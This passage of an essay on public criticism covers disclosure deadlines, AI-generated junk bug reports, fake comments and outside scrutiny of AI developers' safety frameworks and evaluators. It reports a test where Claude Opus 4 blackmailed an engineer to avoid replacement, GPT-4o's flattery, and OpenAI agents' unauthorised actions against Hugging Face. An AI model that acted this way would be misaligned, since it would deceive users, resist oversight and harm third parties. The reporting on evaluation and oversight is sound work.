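The researcher first reports the flaw privately to the company and sets a date for publication. The company can use the time to write a patch, an update that repairs the flaw. On the publication date, the researcher releases the details whether or not the patch is ready. The CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between researchers and companies, adopted a standard deadline of 45 days in 2000. Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to look for flaws in its own and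 other companies' products, chose 90 days. Under Project Zero's 2021 rules, a company that has almost finished its patch can get 14 more days. If the company meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the patch. If criminals are already exploiting the flaw, the company has only seven days to fix it.

Both halves of the routine have a purpose. Immediate publication would tell attackers about the flaw while every user was still exposed. Permanent secrecy would let the company put off the repair indefinitely, and attackers might find the flaw themselves. With a deadline, the company knows that delay will soon become expensive, because customers and attackers will both learn of the flaw on a known day. In the repair condition, *R* < *V* + *q* × *L*, the approaching date pushes *q* towards 1.

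In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, a website that published software flaws, to estimate the chance that a company would release a patch at any given moment if it had not yet done so. Public disclosure made that chance nearly two and a half times as high. For example, if a company had a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, half of such flaws would still be unpatched after about 69 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, half would be patched within about 28 days.

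Companies also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source developers were quicker than makers of closed software. Companies responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed. This suggests that the source of a report mattered, even though anyone with the right skills could have checked the evidence.

The comparison is not an experiment, and a flaw may become public early because attackers are already using it, in which case a company would hurry to repair it anyway. A quick patch may also be poor, and no patch protects users who don't install it. Still, the finding agrees with Project Zero's experience. The team reported in 2022 that companies had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws it had sent them under its 90-day deadline over three years. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. No one can know how many of these flaws the companies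 would have fixed without a deadline.

In China, volunteers who threatened to go to a newspaper got no more from regulators than those who made no threat. Software companies may take a researcher's deadline for publishing a security flaw more seriously, because the researcher can publish without having to interest a reporter, and because teams such as Project Zero have a long record of publishing when they said they would.

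### Who made the companies act?

The person who exposes a company's fault and the person whose reaction the company fears are often different people. The table separates the two as far as the evidence allows.

| Case | Who made the fault public | Whose reaction seems to have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | A regulator, through the local press | Workers with strong unions, and perhaps inspectors |
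| Newspaper closures | Local reporters, until the paper closed | Unclear, though federal regulators imposed the penalties |
| Corporate fraud | Employees, journalists, investors, analysts and regulators | Investors, who cut the share price at once |
| Russian companies | A shareholder, through foreign newspapers | Investors abroad and Russian regulators |
| Restaurant grades | County inspectors | Customers, with no reliable effect on illness |
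| Boycotts | Activists, through the press | The wider public more than the customers who left |
| Software flaws | Security researchers | Customers, and attackers who could use the flaw |

The press appears in most rows, but mainly as a way to reach unions, investors or officials. Its stories hurt companies because these groups could act on them, for example by striking or imposing fines. In the counties without strong unions, Johnson detected no effect from OSHA's press releases.

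The software cases come closest to showing that criticism alone can be enough, since the researchers could neither fine a company nor order a repair. But they had advantages most critics lack. Their evidence was easy to test, a patch usually cost much less than rebuilding the product, and delay exposed the company's own customers to attack. A company that must give up a profitable product to satisfy its critics faces a much larger *R* and may decide to wait for them to lose interest.

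## When does public criticism fail or do harm?

Security researchers can make a software company act because anyone can test their evidence. But people with AI tools can now produce plausible reports much faster than engineers can check them. Such a flood of complaints is one of six ways public criticism can go wrong. Criticism can also make people defend what it condemns, produce promises instead of repairs, punish institutions for being open, push them into mistakes, or help an unjust government survive.

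### More reports than anyone can check

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars and televisions, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at up to 30 billion. The small team that maintains it used to pay strangers between $500 and $10,000 for reporting a security flaw.

Writing such a report once took work, which discouraged people who had found nothing. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk by Stenberg on what changed once language models could do the writing. In May 2025 someone sent curl an alarming report that included an invented debugging session and concerned a function that curl does not contain. About one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, but by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did. If each report takes three hours to check, the time needed to find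 one real flaw rose from about 18 hours to between 60 and 90.

The team asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. The team also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. It stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

The junk largely disappeared that spring, but Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Almost all involved AI, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the junk began. Developers of more than twenty other projects told him they had noticed the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain more of the change than curl's decision to stop paying.

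A correct vulnerability report makes more work for maintainers than a false one, because they have to confirm the flaw, write a patch, find out when the fault entered the code and publish a warning. In a later post (*Tag Archives*), Stenberg said this work took up almost all his days and that he worried about his colleagues' health. The curl team then refused all vulnerability reports for July 2026, except those from customers with paid support contracts, as he had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026).

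Afterwards, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, but he thought it unlikely. The backlog he had feared did not build up. In his weekly email of 8 August, he counted seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed flaw.

Some of the reports are very valuable, however. One that autumn revealed a flaw so serious that the team brought forward its next release, which Stenberg announced on his blog's front page, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. The release also fixed 21 lesser flaws. If an ordinary user had found the serious flaw in early July, curl would not have accepted a report of it for a month.

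### Fake comments

An institution that counts complaints without checking them can also be misled by fake ones. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal "net neutrality" rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York attorney general's investigators concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

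An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents each. The firms its campaign hired copied names and addresses they already held, and one used data stolen in a breach. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of keeping the rules. The FCC repealed the rules, but its chairman had wanted to do so from the start. In internal documents, the industry campaign described its aim as giving him "volume and intellectual cover".

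Defenders of open comment can argue that officials should weigh the reasons people give in a consultation rather than the number of people who give them. Officials can do this only if they can recognise copies, and AI can word every copy differently. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, found that AI-written comments were making duplicates harder for the tax authority to identify, and that the authority had no policy for handling them.

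The volume of comments may also influence officials who are supposed to ignore it. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* describes a 2025 vote on fees for gas heaters in Southern California. The air-quality board, which usually got a handful of comments on an item, received more than 20,000 through an AI-powered campaign platform and rejected the fees by seven votes to five. Staff later contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the messages. Five replies are too few to show how many messages were fake, and the consultant behind the campaign said it had helped real residents to speak up. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over any such fees, so the headline overstates the evidence that the comments swayed the decision.

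### Filters and the people they shut out

Stenberg said that every way of limiting reports makes it harder for everyone to submit one. Different limits affect different people most.

Requiring a deposit makes it expensive to submit junk. One reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each bug report and paying back $20 if the bug was real. Someone whose reports were right 15% of the time would lose an average of $7 on each, while someone who was right more than half the time would make money. A $10 deposit on each comment to the FCC would have added $85 million to the cost of Broadband for America's campaign. But deposits would also keep out people who are short of money, including most applicants for housing benefit.

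Another filter is to give more attention to people with a good record. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg asked for a reporting system with user accounts, limits on how often people can report, and the ability to publish false reports as well as true ones. He expected that projects would eventually need to share information about reporters' behavior. Filtering by record shuts out newcomers and people who need to stay anonymous, and it can reward the wrong people. Jia Tan spent two years earning the trust of the XZ Utils project before sabotaging it, while Andres Freund, who caught the sabotage, had no standing there.

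Triage means sorting complaints so that staff deal with the most urgent or promising ones first. It formally excludes nobody, but the lowest-ranked complaints may never get an answer. Marta's complaint would rank high because a clerk can test it in a minute, while one about a strange smell near a factory would rank low, even if the smell came from something dangerous. curl's rule for July was a form of triage by ability to pay.

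AI can sort public comments cheaply. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses it to judge whether commenters support a proposed rule, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). The law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, which is difficult if nobody can tell how the software reached its answer.

Brookings suggests agencies might also be tempted to develop tools to tell AI-written comments from human ones. Using such tools to discard comments would probably be a mistake, since almost all of the useful reports curl receives now involve AI. It would also exclude people who use AI because they struggle with official language. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) provides for labelling mass comments, which would at least leave them available to read. When anyone can reproduce a fault, it would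 be better for software to test the claim, for example by entering two surnames in the form.

### When shaming backfires

Public criticism can attract wide attention and still make things worse. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, examines criticism that humiliates people by attacking who they are as well as what they did. People tend to favour their own group and to tie their self-esteem to its standing, so if foreigners condemn a widely accepted practice, people in that country may take it as contempt for all of them. Religious and political leaders can then recruit them to defend the practice. If this resistance grows into a lasting movement, the critics may end up further from their goal than when they began.

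Political leaders can gain from being shamed by other countries. In CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective*, the political scientist Rochelle Terman says that people see foreign criticism as a threat to their country's independence and reward leaders who stand up to it. In *Why Shaming Other Countries Often Backfires, with Rochelle Terman*, she also argues that shaming is most common where it is least likely to work. Governments readily condemn their rivals, who have little reason to listen, and go easy on allies they could influence.

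Snyder relies mostly on psychological theory and describes the direct evidence on human rights as mixed. Better evidence is hard to get because governments attract the most criticism when they are becoming more repressive, so shaming and repression can rise together even if neither causes the other. A study described by openDemocracy used data on more than 400 activities by human rights groups and found that their criticism influenced governments, but only under the right conditions. One, according to research Snyder cites, is strong resistance to the government at home.

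So the risk of backlash counts more against some kinds of criticism than against criticism in general. Snyder thinks shaming is least likely to backfire when it comes from inside the group, concerns behaviour people can change, and does not denounce popular customs. The last condition is hard to meet. He looked at ten reports by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and found that the abuses in all ten reflected widely held attitudes. Marta can meet it more easily because few people are proud of a surname box, but she could still provoke a backlash by calling the clerks bigots.

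### Promises instead of repairs

The benefits office might publish a diversity statement instead of repairing its form because outsiders can read a statement more easily than they can test a form. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that this kind of symbolic compliance is normal. Organisations need the support of outsiders who expect them to have certain policies and departments, so they adopt these whether or not the additions help with the work. If the policies and departments conflict with the work, organisations keep them separate from it and discourage close inspection.

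Announcements can also satisfy investors, who have the money and the motive to look closely. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied US companies that announced plans to tie their chief executives' pay to long-term performance. Share prices tended to rise after the announcements, even at companies that never carried out the plans.

Stronger pressure may only produce more announcements. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) examined 221 boycotts and found that companies publicised their good works more after a boycott began, especially if it drew a lot of media attention. A frontier AI developer could also keep its safety framework public while weakening it without saying so.

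Close scrutiny can also make empty gestures riskier. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied 4,750 companies in 45 countries to see which ones published their less harmful environmental effects and kept quiet about the worst. The most damaging companies were less likely to do this, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny. A promise also gives critics something definite to check. If the office announces that its form accepts every name, a reporter can disprove this with one failed application.

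### Penalties for being open

Public criticism can do harm by imposing a transparency penalty, which is the extra criticism an organization receives for disclosing more of its mistakes than others do. Suppose two hospitals each make 50 serious mistakes a year, but one publishes all 50 and the other publishes only 10. A newspaper that counts published mistakes will report that the first hospital is five times as dangerous, and that hospital's managers will have a good reason to publish less next year.

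Activists have reasons to target companies with good reputations. A story about a famous and admired company gets more attention, and a company that boasts of its principles is easy to accuse of hypocrisy. King and McDonnell, in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, found that US companies with stronger reputations were more likely to face boycotts. This is indirect evidence that admitting faults attracts criticism, because a company can be admired without being open about them.

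A more direct example comes from AI. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. In most runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. The scenario was fictional, but it produced many headlines about Claude and blackmail, which a company that had never run the test would have avoided. The next month Anthropic published results from similar tests on models from several developers, and some of its competitors' models had blackmailed about as often.

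Readers can correct for this by asking how hard each institution looked for faults and how much of what it found it published, but few will. A more reliable solution is to require every institution to disclose the same things. China's environment ministry did this when it put hourly readings from all the largest polluters online, so that no plant could look cleaner by withholding its data. Only someone with legal powers can impose such a rule, which is a problem for the view that criticism is enough by itself.

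### When the critics are wrong

Public pressure can also do harm when it succeeds, if the critics are mistaken. In 2013 Japanese newspapers and campaigners publicised cases of girls who had suffered pain and other symptoms after receiving a vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers. That June the health ministry stopped actively recommending the vaccine. Later research in Nagoya found no link between the vaccine and the symptoms, but by then the share of girls getting vaccinated had fallen from about 70% to less than 1%. *Impact of HPV vaccine hesitancy on cervical cancer in Japan* (Simms et al., 2020) estimated that the missed vaccinations between 2013 and 2019 would eventually cause at least 5,000 deaths. The ministry resumed its recommendation in 2022.

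The claim was false, but the process worked as efficiently as it would have for a true one. Someone noticed an apparent fault and made the case, an audience listened, and the institution changed.

It is less clear who was right in a dispute over the AI model GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model after users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. The company later said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. On 7 August it launched a new model, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users demanded it back. Some had built their work around it, and others said they had lost a friend.

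Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could use GPT-4o again. The company restored it for them, promised plenty of notice before any future removal, and made GPT-5 friendlier. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

The users had a fair complaint about the lack of notice, and they knew better than OpenAI how much they relied on the model. But people seldom complain about flattery they enjoy, so the size of the protest was good evidence of what these users wanted but not of whether the model was good for them.

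Institutions can protect themselves by investigating the problem critics report and deciding separately whether to do what they demand. Japan's ministry could have investigated the girls' symptoms while continuing to recommend the vaccine. This is hard to do when the newspapers are full of stories about sick children, and an institution that gets used to overruling its critics will sometimes overrule the ones who are right.

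### Complaints that keep rulers in power

Criticism may help a large injustice last by repairing smaller ones. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found evidence that China's government uses criticism this way. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), they collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before the censors could reach them, and later checked which had disappeared. Posts that attacked officials and their policies were no more likely to disappear than posts that praised them. The censors focused on removing posts about events that might bring people together on the streets, even when those posts supported the government. The researchers got similar results in a 2014 experiment with posts they wrote themselves.

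They suggest that criticism helps the country's leaders identify local officials who are unpopular enough to cause trouble. The leaders can discipline those officials, which gives people with a grievance some relief but no chance to organise. A benefits office could do the same by welcoming complaints about its form and deleting any post that suggests meeting outside the building.

In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) argue that the government had asked for some of the criticism that censors tolerated, through public consultations on new policies. If so, censors may be less tolerant of unsolicited criticism than the original results suggest. None of this research measured whether permitted complaints had kept the government in power longer.

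A defender can reply that cleaner air is worth having under any government. If the volunteers who posted about Chinese factories had kept quiet in the hope that anger would build, people living nearby would have kept breathing the pollution for the sake of a political change that might never come. Still, the objection shows that criticism can improve a country's environmental bureaus without improving the government above them. It also points to a weakness in complaints that censors permit. If regulators respond because they fear protests, they may stop responding once the government becomes very good at preventing protests.

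### What standards should critics meet?

People who accept that criticism can do harm often want critics to follow rules. Most proposed rules would prevent some good criticism as well as some bad, so the dispute is mainly about whether it is worse to allow the bad criticism or to lose the good.

Accuracy is the least controversial standard, but people disagree about how much error to forgive. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a newspaper advertisement had accused the authorities in Alabama of mistreating civil rights protesters. It contained several small errors, such as the name of the song protesters sang and the number of arrests, and a jury had awarded a city commissioner $500,000 for libel. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award and ruled that officials could win such cases only if the critic knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. The court reasoned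 that free debate always produces some errors, and that critics who had to guarantee every fact would keep true claims to themselves.

Some people would hold anyone who publishes a damaging claim to a journalist's standard of evidence, because a false accusation can lead to people losing their jobs and an institution losing months of work. Others object that nobody asks for such evidence before praising an institution. If only criticism has to meet that standard, readers will get too favourable a picture.

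Harsh language attracts readers and may convey how serious a fault is, but it also increases the risk of backlash. Snyder's distinction between behaviour and character helps here. An office can act on a severe criticism of its behaviour, such as "This form has wrongly rejected forty people", but an attack on character, such as "the people who run this office are heartless", doesn't identify anything it can fix.

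Anonymity protects people with a lot to lose, such as employees who expose fraud. But it also prevents readers from judging what a critic knows or stands to gain, which matters whenever they have to take the critic's word. One compromise is for a few trusted people to learn who the critic is, check the critic's position and interests, and publish what they find without the name.

Critics who give their names can declare their interests. A short seller may still be right about a fraud, and readers who know what the seller stands to gain can check the evidence more carefully. Broadband for America's campaign hid the industry's involvement, so its comments looked like the views of ordinary people.

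The remaining dispute is whether critics should show an institution a draft before they publish. Kaufman (2023), in *Run Posts By Orgs*, argues that they usually should, because the institution can correct mistakes in the draft and prepare a reply, so its staff don't have to rush one out while readers are making up their minds. But a draft also gives the institution time to pressure the critic, prepare a publicity campaign or work out who talked to the critic. Sharing a draft and waiting for an answer also take effort, and a volunteer who has to negotiate with a company's lawyers may decide not to publish.

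The fixed deadlines that security researchers set are a workable compromise. Critics of other institutions could allow less time and send a list of factual claims instead of the whole draft. Marta would lose little by giving the benefits office a week to reply, but a clerk about to publish the office's own rejection records would have good reason not to warn it.

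## What can outsiders find out about an AI developer?

Anyone could type two surnames into the benefits form and get the same error Marta got, so she could prove the form was faulty. Critics of a frontier AI developer can test a released model in much the same way. But they can't test a model that only the company's staff use, or watch the company train the next one. To learn about unreleased models and training, they depend on what the developer publishes and on the few outsiders it lets in.

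### What is visible from outside

Anyone with an account can question a released model and publish the answers. For example, users noticed on their own that OpenAI's GPT-4o had begun to flatter them. Outsiders can also read a model's system card, the developer's safety framework, and any documents the company files in court or with financial regulators. Lawsuits occasionally reveal internal emails that the company would not have published.

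Outsiders often cannot repeat the tests that a system card describes. The company may have tested an earlier version of the model, or used questions it keeps secret. Anthropic's longer risk reports have the same weakness. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the February 2026 report's section on the risks of AI automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the section relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey.

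The public version of a report can also sound more certain than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an August 2026 report in which Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up its research. In public, the company said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement therefore matched the company's best guess but left out how unsure the company was.

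Incidents are also hard for outsiders to see. If a model misbehaves during training or while staff are using it, there may be no customer to notice. The public usually finds out only if the developer, a victim or an employee decides to disclose it.

### What the law makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers the models they use internally as well as those they release. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although the law does not make clear what counts as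 a violation.

The law also requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, but they may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published. They must report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, not to the public. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

The European Union's main document is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must review their safety frameworks at least every twelve months. They must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The information goes mainly to this regulator, since signatories have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

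Both sets of rules treat the safety framework as something people can hold a developer to. This works only if the framework makes definite promises and readers can tell when those promises change.

### How much do the frameworks promise?

Stelling and her co-authors carried out their study at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria, which they adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

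Much of the problem was vague wording. Developers wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", and rarely made clear who would make the final decision. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a company promises to keep risk "acceptable" without giving a measure, a critic can't show that it has broken the promise.

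The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from things that at least one competitor already promises to do.

The scores measure what companies have written, not what they do, so a careless company could score well by copying its competitors' promises, and a careful one would score badly if its document were vague. The criteria also build on a proposal from SaferAI itself, and other experts might weight them differently.

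### Changes that developers don't announce

A score also goes out of date when a developer rewrites its framework. Readers who want to know what changed will probably start with the developer's own summary. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much those summaries leave out. A silent revision is a material change to a safety framework that the developer's account of the revision does not identify.

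Zhu, a researcher at the University of Oxford, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each developer had published about its revisions, a total of 43 framework files and nine related documents. Seven developers had at least two numbered or dated versions to compare. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For each commitment, coders recorded whether the new version had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added it, or moved it to another document. A change counted as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly they had to act, what they would disclose or what would follow from a result.

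The last step was to check each material change against the developer's account. Suppose a framework promises a safety test every three months, and the new version promises one every six. If the developer writes that it will now test less often, it has announced the change. If it writes only that it has updated its testing schedule, it has partially announced the change, because readers learn that the schedule changed but not how. If it doesn't mention testing, the change is silent.

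Let *M* be the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number that the developer partially announced and *S* the number it left silent. Zhu defines two versions of the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

OpenAI's revision of its framework, for example, contained 42 material changes. The company announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate is therefore (10 + 14) / 42, or 57%, and the lenient rate is 10 / 42, or 24%.

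Developers published some account of what had changed for eight of the twelve revisions. The other four were all by Elon Musk's company xAI, which published no account, so the following percentages exclude them. Across the eight, developers did not disclose 64% of material changes on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The two figures differ because, for about a third of the changes, developers named only a general area and left readers to find the change themselves.

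Excluding new commitments, 75% of material changes to the frameworks weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. On the strict reading, developers made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

Google DeepMind's safety policy had illustrated one of its danger thresholds with AI research going twice as fast as it did in 2020–2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. The new version of its policy left this to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog covered the change.

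Zhu considers two explanations. One is that the people who write a changelog think of a revision as a few broad themes and lose track of individual commitments. This would explain why they leave so much out, but not why they leave out more of the weakenings. The gap fits better with Meyer and Rowan's theory of symbolic compliance, in which organisations display what outsiders like and say less about the rest. But Zhu doesn't claim that anyone meant to deceive, since staff may just be proud of what they have added. A weakening isn't always a mistake either, since a developer might drop a test because it never worked. Zhu also counted as weakenings any changes that loosened a commitment in one way and tightened it in another, but leaving them out lowers the 75% only to 70%.

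### How far to trust the 64%

AI models did most of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed the uncertain or disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also wrote some of the frameworks, but the coding does not seem to favor the company, whose largest revision has a strict rate of 67%.

Two other Claude models later coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but their agreement about which ones the developers had announced was below the level that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Their coding would still put the strict rate in the sample at 52% or 55%, not far from Zhu's 58%. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, so they affect the strict rate more than the lenient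 one.

The rate also depends on how finely the coders divide a framework, because splitting one promise into three can turn one silent change into three. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has made the same calculation for documents in other fields, such as airlines' safety manuals, so we can't tell whether AI developers are unusually quiet about changes. The exact figures are uncertain, but a reader who relies on a developer's summary will clearly miss a good deal.

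Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Neither the justification required by California nor the changelog required by the EU has to include this, since a company can truthfully explain why it revised a framework without identifying each promise it changed. Silence about changes was slightly more common in revisions published after SB 53 took effect (67%) than in earlier ones (60%), but eight revisions are too few to judge the law by.

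Anthropic already comes close to the remedy when it publishes a redline, a copy marked up to show every edit. Zhu checked one redline and found that it showed all five material changes, including two that the company's other summaries left out. But a redline does not show which edits matter, and Anthropic did not publish one for its largest revision.

Zhu's method suggests that anyone with both versions of a framework and a capable AI model can make a rough list of the changes, without waiting for a new law. The old version isn't always available, though. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers can't check its published list of changes. Developers also changed the text of nine files in Zhu's collection while keeping the same web address or version label.

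Developers disclose more than their safety frameworks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, also covers topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. According to Zhu, the index shows that transparency improved at first and then declined. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in the 2024 edition to about 40 in the 2025 edition. The researchers had changed some of their criteria, so the drop in scores may overstate the decline.

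### Letting evaluators in

Developers can show a few outsiders more than they are willing to publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial of this approach in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before answering. The companies also explained how they used and monitored AI internally.

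The companies could not veto the final report, but they could redact information about themselves. METR mentioned these redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also have dropped out before approving the use of its information, and the public would not have known. METR admits that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant.

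A visit after an incident can reveal more about a particular failure. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes an investigation that METR and Redwood Research published that August. OpenAI's AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand logs of the agents' actions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone after the company commented. They said that the report left out nothing relevant to their conclusions except for cuts they had identified.

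In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called on other developers to do the same. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the company's decisions and talk to its staff. They could therefore check much of what a system card can't show. The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years.

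Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a team from METR began work on similar terms in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. It also cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

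Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, though outside experts had already proposed some. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for placing evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

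### Who decides what evaluators publish?

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that in private negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two people familiar with the talks, who spoke anonymously.

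The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their competitors. The negotiators had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The fear is reasonable, because someone who has seen how one developer trains its models could save another a lot of money. But another source told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be the same information evaluators need to judge a model's risks. For example, details of a training method might help a competitor and also explain why a model behaves dangerously.

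According to the summary in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies were still asking for strict control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

Anthropic replied that the report did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

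Neither reply is a full denial. OpenAI said it could cut information, and Anthropic said it had the power to approve reports by newcomers. Accenture was new to this role, so Anthropic's stricter terms may well have applied to it, although the company did not say so.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced METR's access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company would have no veto over METR's conclusions. But Anthropic kept the power to redact information and used it heavily in the first report.

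METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

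These terms are better than a veto, because a company can't turn a bad verdict into a good one by blacking out the evidence. But readers can't test the verdict and mostly have to trust it, as with Marta's account of a telephone call, so it matters a great deal whether METR is independent.

### Who evaluates the evaluators?

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is nevertheless paying its evaluator, Accenture. Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has an interest in AI's reputation.

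Donations fund METR, though AI companies give it free access to their models. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and objects that Anthropic can take away METR's access at any time.

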